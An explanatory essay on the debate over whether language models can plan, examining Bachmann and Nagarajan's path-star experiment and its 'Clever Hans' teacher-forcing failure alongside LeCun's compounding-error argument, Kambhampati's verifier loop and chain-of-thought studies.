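# Vaishnavh Nagarajan's work in the debate over whether language models can plan

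## What it means to say that a language model cannot plan

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can plan, which roughly means working out where an answer is going before starting to write it.

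Vaishnavh Nagarajan, a research scientist at Google in San Francisco, says he looks for "minimal abstractions, insightful (counter)examples and simple results". His main contribution to this debate follows that approach. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a deliberately easy path-finding problem and showed that small language models failed to learn it.

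People who say that language models can't plan may mean different things, and you can accept any one of the following three arguments while rejecting the other two. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that small errors pile up until a long answer is almost surely wrong. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that models can neither produce plans that work when carried out nor check whether a plan would work. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the usual way of training can fail to teach models to plan at all.

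### Generating and training

"Next-token prediction" is a name for both a way of generating text and a way of training a model.

The generating phase is autoregressive inference. The model samples the first answer token given the question, then the second given the question and the first token, and so on. A mistake in the fifth token therefore becomes part of the input for the sixth.

The training phase uses teacher forcing, which requires a known correct answer. At each position, the model receives the question and the correct answer tokens up to that point, and training raises the probability of the correct next token. Training maximises the sum, over all positions i, of log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), where p is the question and the r's are the tokens of the correct answer. The model's own guesses never enter the input, so if it gets the fifth token wrong, it still receives the correct fifth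 token when it has to predict the sixth.

Developers now train their models further after this, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The forum post *Next token prediction is a misleading term* objects to calling finished models next-token predictors, because the phrase properly describes only the first step of training. The objection is fair about training, but a finished chatbot typically still generates one token at a time, and LeCun's argument depends only on that.

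### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

LeCun has repeated the argument in his lectures, using a slide that describes autoregressive models as "doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of L tokens is correct is then (1 − e)^L, which shrinks exponentially as L grows. LeCun (2024) gave the formula at Harvard without conditions. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, added "assuming independence of errors". In both versions, he says the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

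Bachmann and Nagarajan give an example in which each token has a 1% chance of being wrong and the answer is 200 tokens long. The chance of an answer with no errors is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one error is about 87% (the paper prints 0.86). Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the same point as a half-life, with the chance of success halving about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and about every 700 at 0.1%.

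The algebra is correct, but its assumptions are open to dispute, as Miranda explains. It assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant throughout the answer, and that the model never recovers from an error.

Independence matters least, I-need-it-for-the-formula appearances aside.

Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself, in a 2024 interview, called the independence of errors a strong assumption. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version of the argument doesn't need it. They define e as the chance of a wrong token when every earlier token is right, so the chance of getting all L tokens right is (1 − e)^L. This holds even if errors cluster after the first mistake, because by then the answer is already imperfect.

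The constant error rate is harder to defend. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out that most tokens are easy, citing studies that suggest only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. They therefore use two error rates in the formula, a high one for these key tokens and one near zero for the rest, and conclude that accuracy decays much more slowly than on LeCun's curve.

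Concentrating the errors in a few key tokens doesn't by itself make long answers more reliable. If all the risk in the earlier 200-token answer, with its two expected errors, falls on 18 key tokens (9% of the total), each key token goes wrong 11% of the time. The chance of an error-free answer is then about 12%, slightly lower than before. That chance falls more slowly than exponentially with length only if key tokens become rarer as answers get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis but have no new measurements to support it.

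The error rate per step can also rise as a task gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an accuracy cliff on repetitive, deterministic tasks, typically between 10 and 300 items, where accuracy drops faster than a single exponential. Tasks of that length are far too short to fill the model's context window.

That leaves recovery, which I think is the crux.

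LeCun's definition rules out recovery, because an answer that has left the set of correct answers can't return to it. But a model that writes a wrong line, notices the error and corrects it may still finish with a correct answer, and in that case the wrong line never took the answer outside the set. Miranda suggests modelling this as a chain with two states, on track and off track, with a chance e of going off track and a chance r of getting back at each step. The probability of being on track then settles at r/(r + e) instead of falling to zero. For a 1% error rate and a 10% recovery rate, that is about 91%.

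The most direct test of whether real models recover comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, because the prompt supplies each step. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of the main group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

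Sinha and colleagues then edited the history. With a faultless record behind them, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record, accuracy dropped, and it dropped further the more errors they planted. Larger models were no more immune to this. So errors bred errors, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how fast this could go: if earlier errors feed later ones with strength c, a base failure rate q grows to about q(1 + c)^(t − 1) by step t. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the failure rate reaches 7% by step 100. (The numbers are only illustrative, and the paper doesn't fit the equation to data.)

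The effect vanished in Qwen3 models that write out a chain of thought, intermediate text before the final answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. A separate test measured how many steps a model could carry out in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the error rate is constant, that is about one error in 10,000 steps.

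However, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation don't recover. LeCun's formula works reasonably well for a model that must give a long answer immediately, with any mistake making the whole answer wrong, but poorly for one that has room to work and a way to catch mistakes.

LeCun also has an objection that doesn't depend on the formula. For him, planning means search, in which a system uses a model of the world to predict the results of imagined actions and looks for the sequence that best meets its objective. On this view, passing an input once through a fixed number of layers isn't planning. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) grants that AI writes code and wins at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but asks why it can't solve new problems at first sight "by searching for a solution".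 The Decoder reports that Adam Brown, who debated LeCun, replied that models do solve olympiad problems absent from their training data. That is good evidence about what models can solve, but it doesn't settle whether they do it by anything LeCun would call search.

### Kambhampati's thesis and the external verifier

Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that the compounding argument assumes training has succeeded. If a model gets each next token right 99% of the time, it has more or less learned the plan but makes mistakes in carrying it out. A separate program might then check the output, back up to the error and try another continuation.

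In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also want a separate checker, but for the more pessimistic reason that, in their view, autoregressive models can't plan or verify plans by themselves.

Under their strict standard, a planner must know which actions exist in the domain, what each requires and what each changes. It must also assemble that knowledge into a plan that someone could execute, in which no step uses up a resource or undoes a condition that another step needs. They think many claims that models can plan rest on domain knowledge alone. For example, a model's "wedding plan" can look sensible because nobody executes it line by line.

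They offer several reasons for thinking that models retrieve plans rather than construct them. Performance falls when researchers disguise the names of actions and objects, which doesn't affect conventional planning software. Results also got worse when Kambhampati's group had GPT-4 critique its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and went on to propose others.

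Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that a system that spends constant time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning, since some questions are much harder than others. This argument works for a single token but is weaker against a model that writes a long chain of thought, which can spend more computation on a harder question. They answer that chain-of-thought prompting or training changes the original task, so part of the dispute is over what "by themselves" includes. Their evidence comes from models from 2024 or earlier.

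Their constructive proposal, LLM-Modulo, is a loop. The model proposes a plan, and external verifiers test it, for example against a formal description of what each action requires and does. A controller puts the problems they find into a new prompt, and the model tries again until all the correctness verifiers accept the plan. Any plan the loop returns is correct by the verifiers' standards, however unreliable the model is. The loop can't guarantee that it will find a good plan, since that depends on what the model proposes.

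This is close to the check-and-backtrack program that Bachmann and Nagarajan have in mind, but the two sides interpret it differently.

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's view, checking might draw out a plan the model has already learned, whereas Kambhampati holds that the model guesses and the verifier supplies the rigour. If he is right, the loop of guessing and checking should help little in domains where the model's guesses are poor, and his group did find much smaller gains on the disguised problems.

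### Lookahead tasks and the failure of training

Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim concerns an earlier stage. In a lookahead task, a model must work out a later token before it can write an earlier one. Addition is a simple example. Since 499 + 500 is 999 and 499 + 501 is 1000, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the numbers being added. This is why people who add by hand start from the right, but a model that writes from left to right has to commit to the first digit first.

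They argue that on such tasks, teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor. During training, the model sees the correct earlier tokens, which can make the later tokens easy to predict by a shortcut. The model then fits most of the answer without learning how to work out the answer as a whole, and it gets little help with predicting the early token that required planning. Their path-star task, in which the model must find the route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named end point, isolates this failure.

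Compounding errors occur when a model knows the right route but slips somewhere along a very long path. This is a different fault from choosing the wrong branch at the first step, after which a model can follow that branch without error to the wrong end. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that checking and backtracking may fix a model that slips, but that no program added afterwards can fix one that chooses the wrong branch.

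That conclusion is too strong for their own example. On a star with five branches, a verifier that rejects wrong endings and forbids branches already tried would reach the goal in at most five attempts. The model would still not have learned to plan, but the combined system would solve the problem. This approach becomes impractical when a task has many such choices and no way to check them one at a time, since ten five-way choices make nearly ten million combinations.

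### The chain-rule defence

The standard defence of next-token prediction is a piece of elementary probability. By the chain rule, the probability of any answer to a question p is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, …, r_L | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(r_L | p, r₁, …, r_L₋₁)

Every distribution over sequences, including that of a perfect planner's answers, has a next-token predictor that reproduces it. Generating one token at a time therefore does not rule out perfect planning in principle.

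*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) describes a stronger claim, made earlier by some enthusiasts, that next-token training could lead directly to superintelligence because a perfect predictor would have to predict everything.

But the chain rule only shows that the right probabilities exist. Suppose a model is given a 600-digit number and must produce the first digit of its smallest prime factor. In the correct next-token distribution, one digit has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find the digit. A network must be able to compute the right probabilities, and training must then find the settings that make it do so.

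Learning theory gives the defence firmer support. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee that applies when the class of models contains the true distribution. If training finds the best fit to n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the squared distance between the learned and true distributions over whole answers is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n, where N is the number of models in the class. The length of the answer doesn't appear in this bound. So next-token training doesn't inevitably produce compounding errors, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests looking for their source in architecture, data or optimisation.

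When the class doesn't contain the true distribution, the guarantee no longer holds. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token training can then produce a model whose error grows with the length of the answer, even though the class contains a much better one.

None of this answers Bachmann and Nagarajan's objection to next-token training. The bound is useful only when there are many examples relative to the size of the class, and a neural network can fit its training data in many ways, some of which fail on new questions. In their experiments, a network that failed under teacher forcing learned several of the same path-star graphs almost perfectly once they changed the training method, so the network could represent the solution even though training with teacher forcing had not produced it.

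## What Nagarajan's path-finding experiment showed and how far its authors took it

The path-star task requires a single decision. Take a graph with node 17 at its centre and five separate paths leading outwards:

- 17 → 42 → 8 → 63 → 91
- 17 → 5 → 77 → 30 → 12
- 17 → 88 → 21 → 54 → 3
- 17 → 60 → 39 → 14 → 72
- 17 → 26 → 95 → 48 → 66

The model receives the 20 links as pairs of numbers in random order (30 12, then 17 42, then 39 14 and so on), with the node nearer the centre always first in its pair. It then receives the centre, 17, and a goal, say 12. The correct answer is 17, 5, 77, 30, 12.

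The five nodes next to the centre look equally promising at first, because nothing about node 5 reveals that its path ends at 12. Working backwards from 12 involves no choices. Only one pair ends in 12, and it begins with 30. Only one pair ends in 30, and it begins with 77. Two more lookups give 5 and then 17, and reversing the chain gives the answer. But a model that writes from left to right must do these backward lookups internally before it writes 5, so the task requires lookahead.

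### How the training goes wrong

Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct 5 when it must predict 77. Only one pair starts with 5, so the model can find that pair and copy its second number. It can get 30 from 77 and 12 from 30 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. More training data wouldn't help, because the cheat works equally well on any number of training graphs.

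Most known shortcuts in language models use the question to predict the answer. For instance, a model might guess the leading digits of a product from the leading digits of the factors, a shortcut whose weakness appears when the numbers get longer. With the Clever Hans cheat, the model instead uses one part of the answer to predict the next. This is possible only because training reveals the answer, and the model fails even on new questions of exactly the kind it trained on.

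The cheat can't supply node 5, because five pairs start with 17. Early in training, the model's errors on 77, 30 and 12 could in principle push it towards working out the whole path. But once the cheat predicts those nodes almost perfectly, they produce almost no error for the model to learn from. That leaves one right-or-wrong signal per graph, for the node after the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this signal is too weak to learn from, so the model picks one of the five branches at random and follows it to the end.

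### Why one node is so hard to learn by itself

To get from the goal to node 5, the network has to chain three lookups: 12 to 30, 30 to 77 and 77 to 5. Suppose each step has ten candidate operations, such as "find this number in the list and take the number k places before it" for ten values of k. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible chains, and one of them is right.

If training marked each step separately, the network could find the correct steps one at a time in at most 30 trials. But if training marks only the final result, a chain with two correct steps and one wrong one lands on an arbitrary node and scores no better than a chain with no correct steps, so the score doesn't reflect partial progress. A path of 20 nodes, counting the centre, needs 18 lookups and has 10¹⁸ possible chains.

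Proposition 3 in the paper is the general version. If a task requires a chain of l operations, each drawn from a set C of candidates, learning takes time that grows at least as fast as |C|^l. This assumes that changing any one operation completely changes the tokens the model is still learning from, and that those tokens are the only supervision left.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also list cases where the claim does not hold. The model may already have learned the right steps in earlier training. The graph may be so small that the training data covers nearly every arrangement of it. Or the path may be so short that the node after the centre is also the one before the goal.

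One of their exceptions applies to the path-star task. Every lookup in the chain is the same operation, so a network biased towards repeating one operation would have 10 chains to try instead of 1,000. Repetition also allows faster parallel solutions. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky constructed a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that chains k similar lookups with about log₂ k layers.

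Proposition 3 therefore explains why the node after the centre might be hard to learn, but it doesn't prove that training must fail on this task. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) later added a more formal argument, which relates predicting that node alone to parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity is very hard for transformers to learn for a similar reason. Changing a single digit flips the answer, so a partial solution doesn't improve the prediction.

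### What the models did

In the experiments that provide most of their evidence, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node numbers drawn at random from 100 possibilities, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. So if a model failed, the cause wasn't that the test questions were longer or harder than those in training.

The researchers used three models. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, and GPT-2 Large is a 36-layer transformer pretrained on ordinary text. Mamba, also trained from scratch, is a recurrent network that keeps a running memory of the text instead of referring back to all of it. Networks sometimes learn a task long after they have fitted the training data, so the researchers trained the two smaller models for up to 500 passes through the data. GPT-2 Large usually fitted the data perfectly after about 10 passes,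 so the evidence against late learning is weaker for that model.

The results for five paths of five nodes each, counting the centre, were as follows. Random guessing among the branches would score 20%.

| Test | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, whole path correct | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Cheat test, follows a random branch to its end | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
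| Training on reversed answers | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Teacherless training | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

With ordinary training, all three models did no better than guessing. This was also true on graphs of other shapes, where accuracy was about 49% with two paths and 8% to 10% with ten. On graphs with twenty paths, the models had difficulty fitting even the training data, so those results provide little evidence about the cheat.

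For the cheat test, the researchers placed the model on a random branch and let it continue. In the example above, a model that receives 17 and 88 would then write 21, 54 and 3, although the goal is 12. This confirms that the models had learned to follow links. It doesn't by itself show that they hadn't learned to plan, because a good planner forced onto the wrong branch might also have continued to the end. The case for the mechanism also depends on the models' chance-level accuracy on the node after the centre, and on what happened when the researchers changed the training.

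One such change was to remove the rest of the path and train GPT-2 Large to predict only the node after the centre. It scored 18.9%, which is again chance. So the node seems hard to learn alone even without the cheat, and the cheat takes away the help that the later nodes could have given. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and reports that one of the original paper's authors confirmed this reading in correspondence.

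Reversing the answers made the task easy for every model. When the target is 12, 30, 77, 5, 17, the model can find each number with one lookup from the number before it. This shows that the models can learn the lookups, but not that they can do several before writing anything, as the original task requires.

Teacherless training provides the evidence on that point. The model is still trained to predict every node of the path, but dummy tokens replace the earlier answer nodes in its input, so it must predict each node from the graph and the goal. Dummy tokens also replace those nodes at test time, so the model has to work out the path internally. GPT-2 Large did this on 99% of the five-path graphs. During training it became accurate on the later nodes sooner than on the earlier ones, as you would expect if it was learning to work backwards from the goal.

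However, teacherless training usually failed, succeeding in five of 18 combinations of model and graph. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest of the six graph shapes and Mamba on none, and both scored zero on the five-path graph. GPT-2 Large reached 98.8% on two paths of length 10 but scored zero on two paths of length 20 and on twenty paths of length 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan think the teacherless objective was often too hard for the models even to fit the training data. The results are therefore much better evidence for their diagnosis than for teacherless training as a solution.

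### How little the errors accumulated

Bachmann and Nagarajan also checked whether compounding errors, the subject of LeCun's argument, could explain the results. They trained GPT-Mini on graphs with paths of various lengths, gave it the correct node after the centre and let it write the rest. The chance of a faultless path declined exponentially with length, as LeCun's formula predicts, but so slowly that it stayed very high even on paths of length 40.

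In the cheat test, GPT-2 Large followed 99.7% of paths of length 20 correctly to the end, which means 18 correct nodes in a row after the one it was given. If the error rate was constant, that is about one wrong node in 6,000. The same model chose the wrong branch about half the time on two-path graphs, so almost all of the failure happened at the first decision.

This separates the two problems cleanly here, but it can't show that compounding errors are unimportant in other tasks. Following links in a list is about as easy as a long task can be, so a model should make few errors on it.

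### The paper's broad claims and its appendix

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe their result's importance in sweeping terms. They open the published abstract by asking whether "a mere next-token predictor" can "faithfully model human thinking", and they call their finding "total in-distribution failure". In the conclusion, they write that the failure "casts a shadow over more complex tasks".

Their appendix on limitations is far more cautious. They say their arguments are empirical and conceptual, and that they give no formal proof. They haven't shown the failure in very large models, and name Llama 2 and Mistral among those they didn't test. They also haven't worked out which other tasks are affected, and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to everyday text generation.

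They also expect that some models could get around the problem, perhaps through earlier training on path-finding worked out step by step, or by using a picture of the graph. They regard these as fixes for this one puzzle and think other new tasks could still cause the same trouble. That may be right, but the paper doesn't identify such a task and test it to the same standard.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main example of a more complex task is story-writing, though their claim about it is a conjecture. In their imagined plot, Alex and Bob are fighting an evil king. Bob suddenly turns on Alex and loses, then reveals that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. An author has to decide on this explanation before writing the betrayal. But in teacher-forced training, the model is given the betrayal and the confession before it has to predict the explanation, so it can fit the explanation by simple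 deduction. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it would then learn to treat betrayals as arbitrary events and write stories with random twists and contrived endings. They acknowledge that this is hard to test.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because each later node in the path-star graph follows with certainty from the one before. Once a model has learned the cheat, it can learn nothing more from those nodes. A betrayal and a confession narrow down how a story continues but leave many possibilities open, so the model still makes errors in predicting the later text. It could learn something from those errors about how plots fit together, but how much is an open question that the experiment doesn't address.

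### Nagarajan's later answers

Nagarajan has since posted an *FAQ* beside the paper on his homepage that narrows the claim further. The most common challenge is that a current language model solves the puzzle easily. Nagarajan replies that the result concerns a future skill that no current model has, not what existing models can do. He asks whether training a model with next-token prediction on many demonstrations of that skill is guaranteed to teach it.

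This is a good reply, because one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. But it also means that the experiment isn't evidence that a particular chatbot can't plan. The paper isn't refuted if a model solves the puzzle, or confirmed if one fails at some other planning task.

Asked whether reinforcement learning or chain of thought would help, Nagarajan answers "Totally!" Chain of thought would help because a model that writes 12, 30, 77, 5 before its answer replaces one hard prediction with a series of easy ones. The results on reversed answers suggest that a model could learn to do this.

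Reinforcement learning is less obviously useful without that intermediate text. A model guessing among five branches would earn a reward one time in five, so rewards wouldn't be rare. But a reward for choosing node 5 contains no more information than the correct answer, which the model already received in ordinary training and couldn't learn from.

Nagarajan adds three reservations. A better training objective might save a lot of data and computation before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may not teach skills the model lacks entirely, especially where rewards are rare, as they may be in creative work. And some tasks may not break down into written steps.

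He also agrees that the striking failure needs paths that don't branch, and that language does branch. Branching stops the cheat from working because if node 77 led to both 30 and 51, the model could no longer predict the next node from 77 alone and would have to use the goal. A fork near the end of a path requires only a short lookahead, so learning to handle it could help the model learn the harder decision at the centre. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models do begin to learn planning under ordinary training on a branching tree that rules out the cheat. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and two colleagues now describe the path-star task as "adversarially designed" to make next-token training fail, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025).

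The length of the paths matters too. In each experiment, all the graphs had paths of the same length, and Nagarajan expects that a model trained on a mixture of difficulties would solve the task. On the shortest paths, the node after the centre is one lookup away from the goal. Once the model has learned that lookup, it needs to learn only one more for slightly longer paths, and so on. In the earlier example, this brings the search back down from 1,000 chains to about 30 trials.

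Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed that training on a mixture of shorter and longer problems can work on a related task. Their models had to find the most recent earlier appearance of a letter in a string, move to the letter that followed it, and repeat this up to 16 times. They trained each model on a random mixture of 0 to 16 repetitions. Four-layer models learned to handle up to 4 repetitions, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models all 16. Frydenlund (2025) later found in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that mixing path lengths made the path-star task itself learnable.

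After these concessions, Nagarajan still argues that ordinary training may waste supervision that the data already contains, even if a model eventually recovers from the cheat. He points to an experiment on three-digit addition, in which GPT-Mini needed fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and fewer still when it wrote the digits of the answer in reverse.

Addition may allow a partial version of the cheat. When two single digits add up to 10 or more, the last digit of the sum is more likely to be small. Of the 45 such pairs, nine give a sum ending in 0 and only one gives a sum ending in 8. A model given the correct leading 1 can therefore predict the next digit more accurately without adding anything. The effect on learning is much milder than in the path-star task, but it is probably a better guide to how much the cheat would harm learning in practice. Nobody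 has yet measured that harm for ordinary text in these experiments.

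## How critics and defenders of language models have used the result

LeCun and Kambhampati are the best-known critics of the idea that language models can plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite both in their paper on the path-star result, but four later papers from the critics and their collaborators don't cite Bachmann and Nagarajan.

### Who cites whom

Bachmann and Nagarajan credit the compounding-errors argument to several sources, the oldest from 2006. One is a lecture by LeCun, *Do large language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* They also list energy-based models as one of several alternatives to next-token prediction, citing a 2023 paper by Dawid and LeCun. These models score how well the parts of an answer fit together.

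Bachmann and Nagarajan cite three papers from Kambhampati's group as reports of failure on planning problems posed in words. One introduces PlanBench, a set of planning tests. The others study how well models plan and whether they can improve their plans by criticising them. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their own counterexample can be seen as formalising the intuition behind such reports.

Both critics had taken their positions before the path-star paper appeared in March 2024, so its result can't be what persuaded them. Kambhampati's group released PlanBench in 2022, and LeCun published a proposal for a different kind of architecture the same year.

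Two of Nagarajan's papers would be relevant to the critics' later work. One is the path-star paper. The other is *Think before you speak*, by Goyal, Nagarajan and four colleagues, which trains models with meaningless "pause" tokens so that they can do more computation before they answer. Neither paper is in the reference lists of these four:

- Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the Kambhampati group's evaluation of OpenAI's o1 models (October 2024 version)
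- Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, the same group's study of intermediate tokens
- *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a 2026 position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues
- Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, a proposal for changing how language models train

The absence of the pause-token paper is more surprising, because *Beyond Semantics* and the position paper both address whether intermediate tokens need to mean anything, and both cite *Let's think dot by dot*, a 2024 study of models that write filler tokens before answering. Either critic may have discussed Nagarajan's work in a talk, a post or another paper, but the four reference lists don't support describing either critic as relying on it.

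### LeCun's complaint about teacher forcing

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero come closest to Nagarajan's subject because they criticise teacher forcing directly. Their complaint is exposure bias, in which a model trained only to continue correct text may do badly when it has to continue its own output.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish their finding from compounding errors because the path-star models fail at the first decision. In an appendix, they distinguish it from exposure bias for the same reason.

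Huang and colleagues keep next-token training but add a second term to the quantity that training minimises. The term is a small multiple of 1 − cos(hₜ − hᵣ, hᵣ − hₛ), where h is the network's internal state at positions s < r < t in a text. It is zero when the states move in a straight line. On a task that turns English descriptions into regular expressions (search patterns for text), a model trained this way on a sixteenth of the data matched the accuracy of ordinary training on all of it.

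This is a much smaller change than the redesign LeCun calls for in lectures. It also leaves the Clever Hans cheat available, because the correct earlier nodes would still be in the input. The extra term ties the internal states together, so it might carry some information about later nodes back to the first decision. Huang and colleagues didn't try it on path-star graphs, so their results are not evidence for or against Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis.

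### Readings that go further than the paper

In the 2024 paper that reproduced the failure, Frydenlund describes the path-star task as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. Like Bachmann and Nagarajan, Frydenlund treats the extension to more complex planning as a conjecture.

Frydenlund's 2025 paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, presents the result alongside the Kambhampati group's tests as possible evidence against the whole paradigm. Bachmann and Nagarajan also cite that group, which invites the comparison, but the two kinds of evidence are quite different.

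Kambhampati's group tests already trained models on problems such as Blocksworld, which requires rearranging blocks into specified stacks. In tests reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of 600 small problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, no ordinary model reached 5%. GPT-4 still solved only 10% when they gave it the translation back into the original Blocksworld terms.

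That is good evidence that these models weren't working from the stated rules. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be the training objective, the training data or the lack of room to write out intermediate steps before answering. Bachmann and Nagarajan controlled the training, so they have much stronger grounds for blaming the objective, but only on one artificial task. Nobody in either group has shown that the Clever Hans cheat explains the Blocksworld failures.

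The argument also depends on what "the paradigm" includes. In the same tests, o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues call it a fundamentally different kind of model and guess that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve its chains of thought. If they are right, the earlier failures count against models that have only ordinary training and answer immediately, but much less against models that are trained further and write out intermediate steps.

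*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) stretches the result in a different way, by listing cascading errors among the failures that Bachmann and Nagarajan identified. This is understandable, because their paper formalises cascading errors as "Failure 1" before introducing the two training failures as 2a and 2b. But Failure 1 is the existing criticism that they want to distinguish from their own. They include a proposition stating that, on the path-finding task, a model can have either problem without the other.

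The difference affects which remedy to try. To reduce cascading errors, researchers have trained models on a mixture of correct answers and the models' own output, to give them practice continuing from imperfect text. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this doesn't help a model that never learned to predict the next step well.

### The defence from chain of thought

Defenders of next-token prediction had evidence before the path-star paper. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were better than humans at predicting the next token of web text. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that a model could predict tokens well and still plan poorly, and that the models may have done better partly because they store more general knowledge than people do.

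The more relevant defence is Malach's 2023 paper, *Auto-regressive next-token predictors are universal learners*. As Bachmann and Nagarajan describe it, Malach shows that models trained on next-token prediction can learn complicated multi-step tasks, including some that are otherwise unlearnable, if the training data includes the result of each step before the final answer. They say this is compatible with the path-star result, which came later, although Malach's title seems to contradict it.

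The two results are compatible because of the order of the tokens. A training text that gave the route in reverse before the answer would satisfy Malach's condition. The ordinary training text contains the same nodes, but only after the decision they would have helped with. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "hindsight" chain of thought, and add that Malach's result doesn't fully explain how GPT-2 Large used it under teacherless training.

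So the defence works if the model has the steps to learn from. People can write out the steps for arithmetic, but a published novel rarely includes the author's plan, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say it's unclear how anyone would supply it.

Reasoning models partly avoid this problem. As Kambhampati and colleagues describe DeepSeek's training of R1, the model writes its own intermediate tokens, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes successful outputs more likely. This method doesn't require people to write the steps, but it does require a way to check the answer, which is much easier for a sum than for a plot twist.

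The Kambhampati group and Bachmann and Nagarajan make very similar points about reinforcement learning, but neither cites the other for them. Bachmann and Nagarajan write that the updates in reinforcement learning "boil down to teacher-forcing on the model's own generated answer". Kambhampati and colleagues describe R1's training as close to ordinary supervised training on a filtered set of the model's own outputs. There is no recorded evidence that either group influenced the other.

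*Beyond Semantics* makes the chain-of-thought defence harder to interpret. Its experiments used networks of about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training data for some networks contained only the correct routes. For others, it also included, before each route, a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to find it. For a third group, the researchers swapped these records between problems, so that each described an unrelated maze.

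The networks that were trained only on routes solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Those trained with correct search records solved 79.9%, and those trained with swapped records solved 83.3%. On a different type of maze, made by another generator, the network trained with correct records solved none and the one trained with swapped records solved 11.7%.

This is consistent with Malach's theorem, which says that correct steps are enough for learning, not that they are necessary. But it means that a gain from chain of thought doesn't prove that the model learned the steps. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the intermediate tokens matters more than their meaning. Alternatively, the extra tokens may simply let the network do more computation, which is the idea behind Nagarajan's pause tokens.

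The networks that scored 10.0% learned from correct routes alone, much as the path-star models did. A corridor with no side turnings would allow something like the Clever Hans cheat, but each junction requires lookahead. The low score fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, but it is weak evidence for it because Valmeekam and colleagues didn't test whether their networks had learned the cheat.

### What a verifier can rescue

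A verifier that rules out failed branches can solve a five-branch star within five attempts, although Bachmann and Nagarajan hold that nothing added after training can help. Resampling without a record of failed branches is a weaker use of a verifier. Neither Bachmann and Nagarajan nor Kambhampati's group calculates how well it would do, though the calculation is simple.

A model that picks one of five paths at random and follows it correctly to the end has a 1/5 chance of reaching the goal. If a verifier checks each attempt and the model starts again after each failure, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The combined system solves most of the puzzles by search, although the model has learned nothing about which path to choose.

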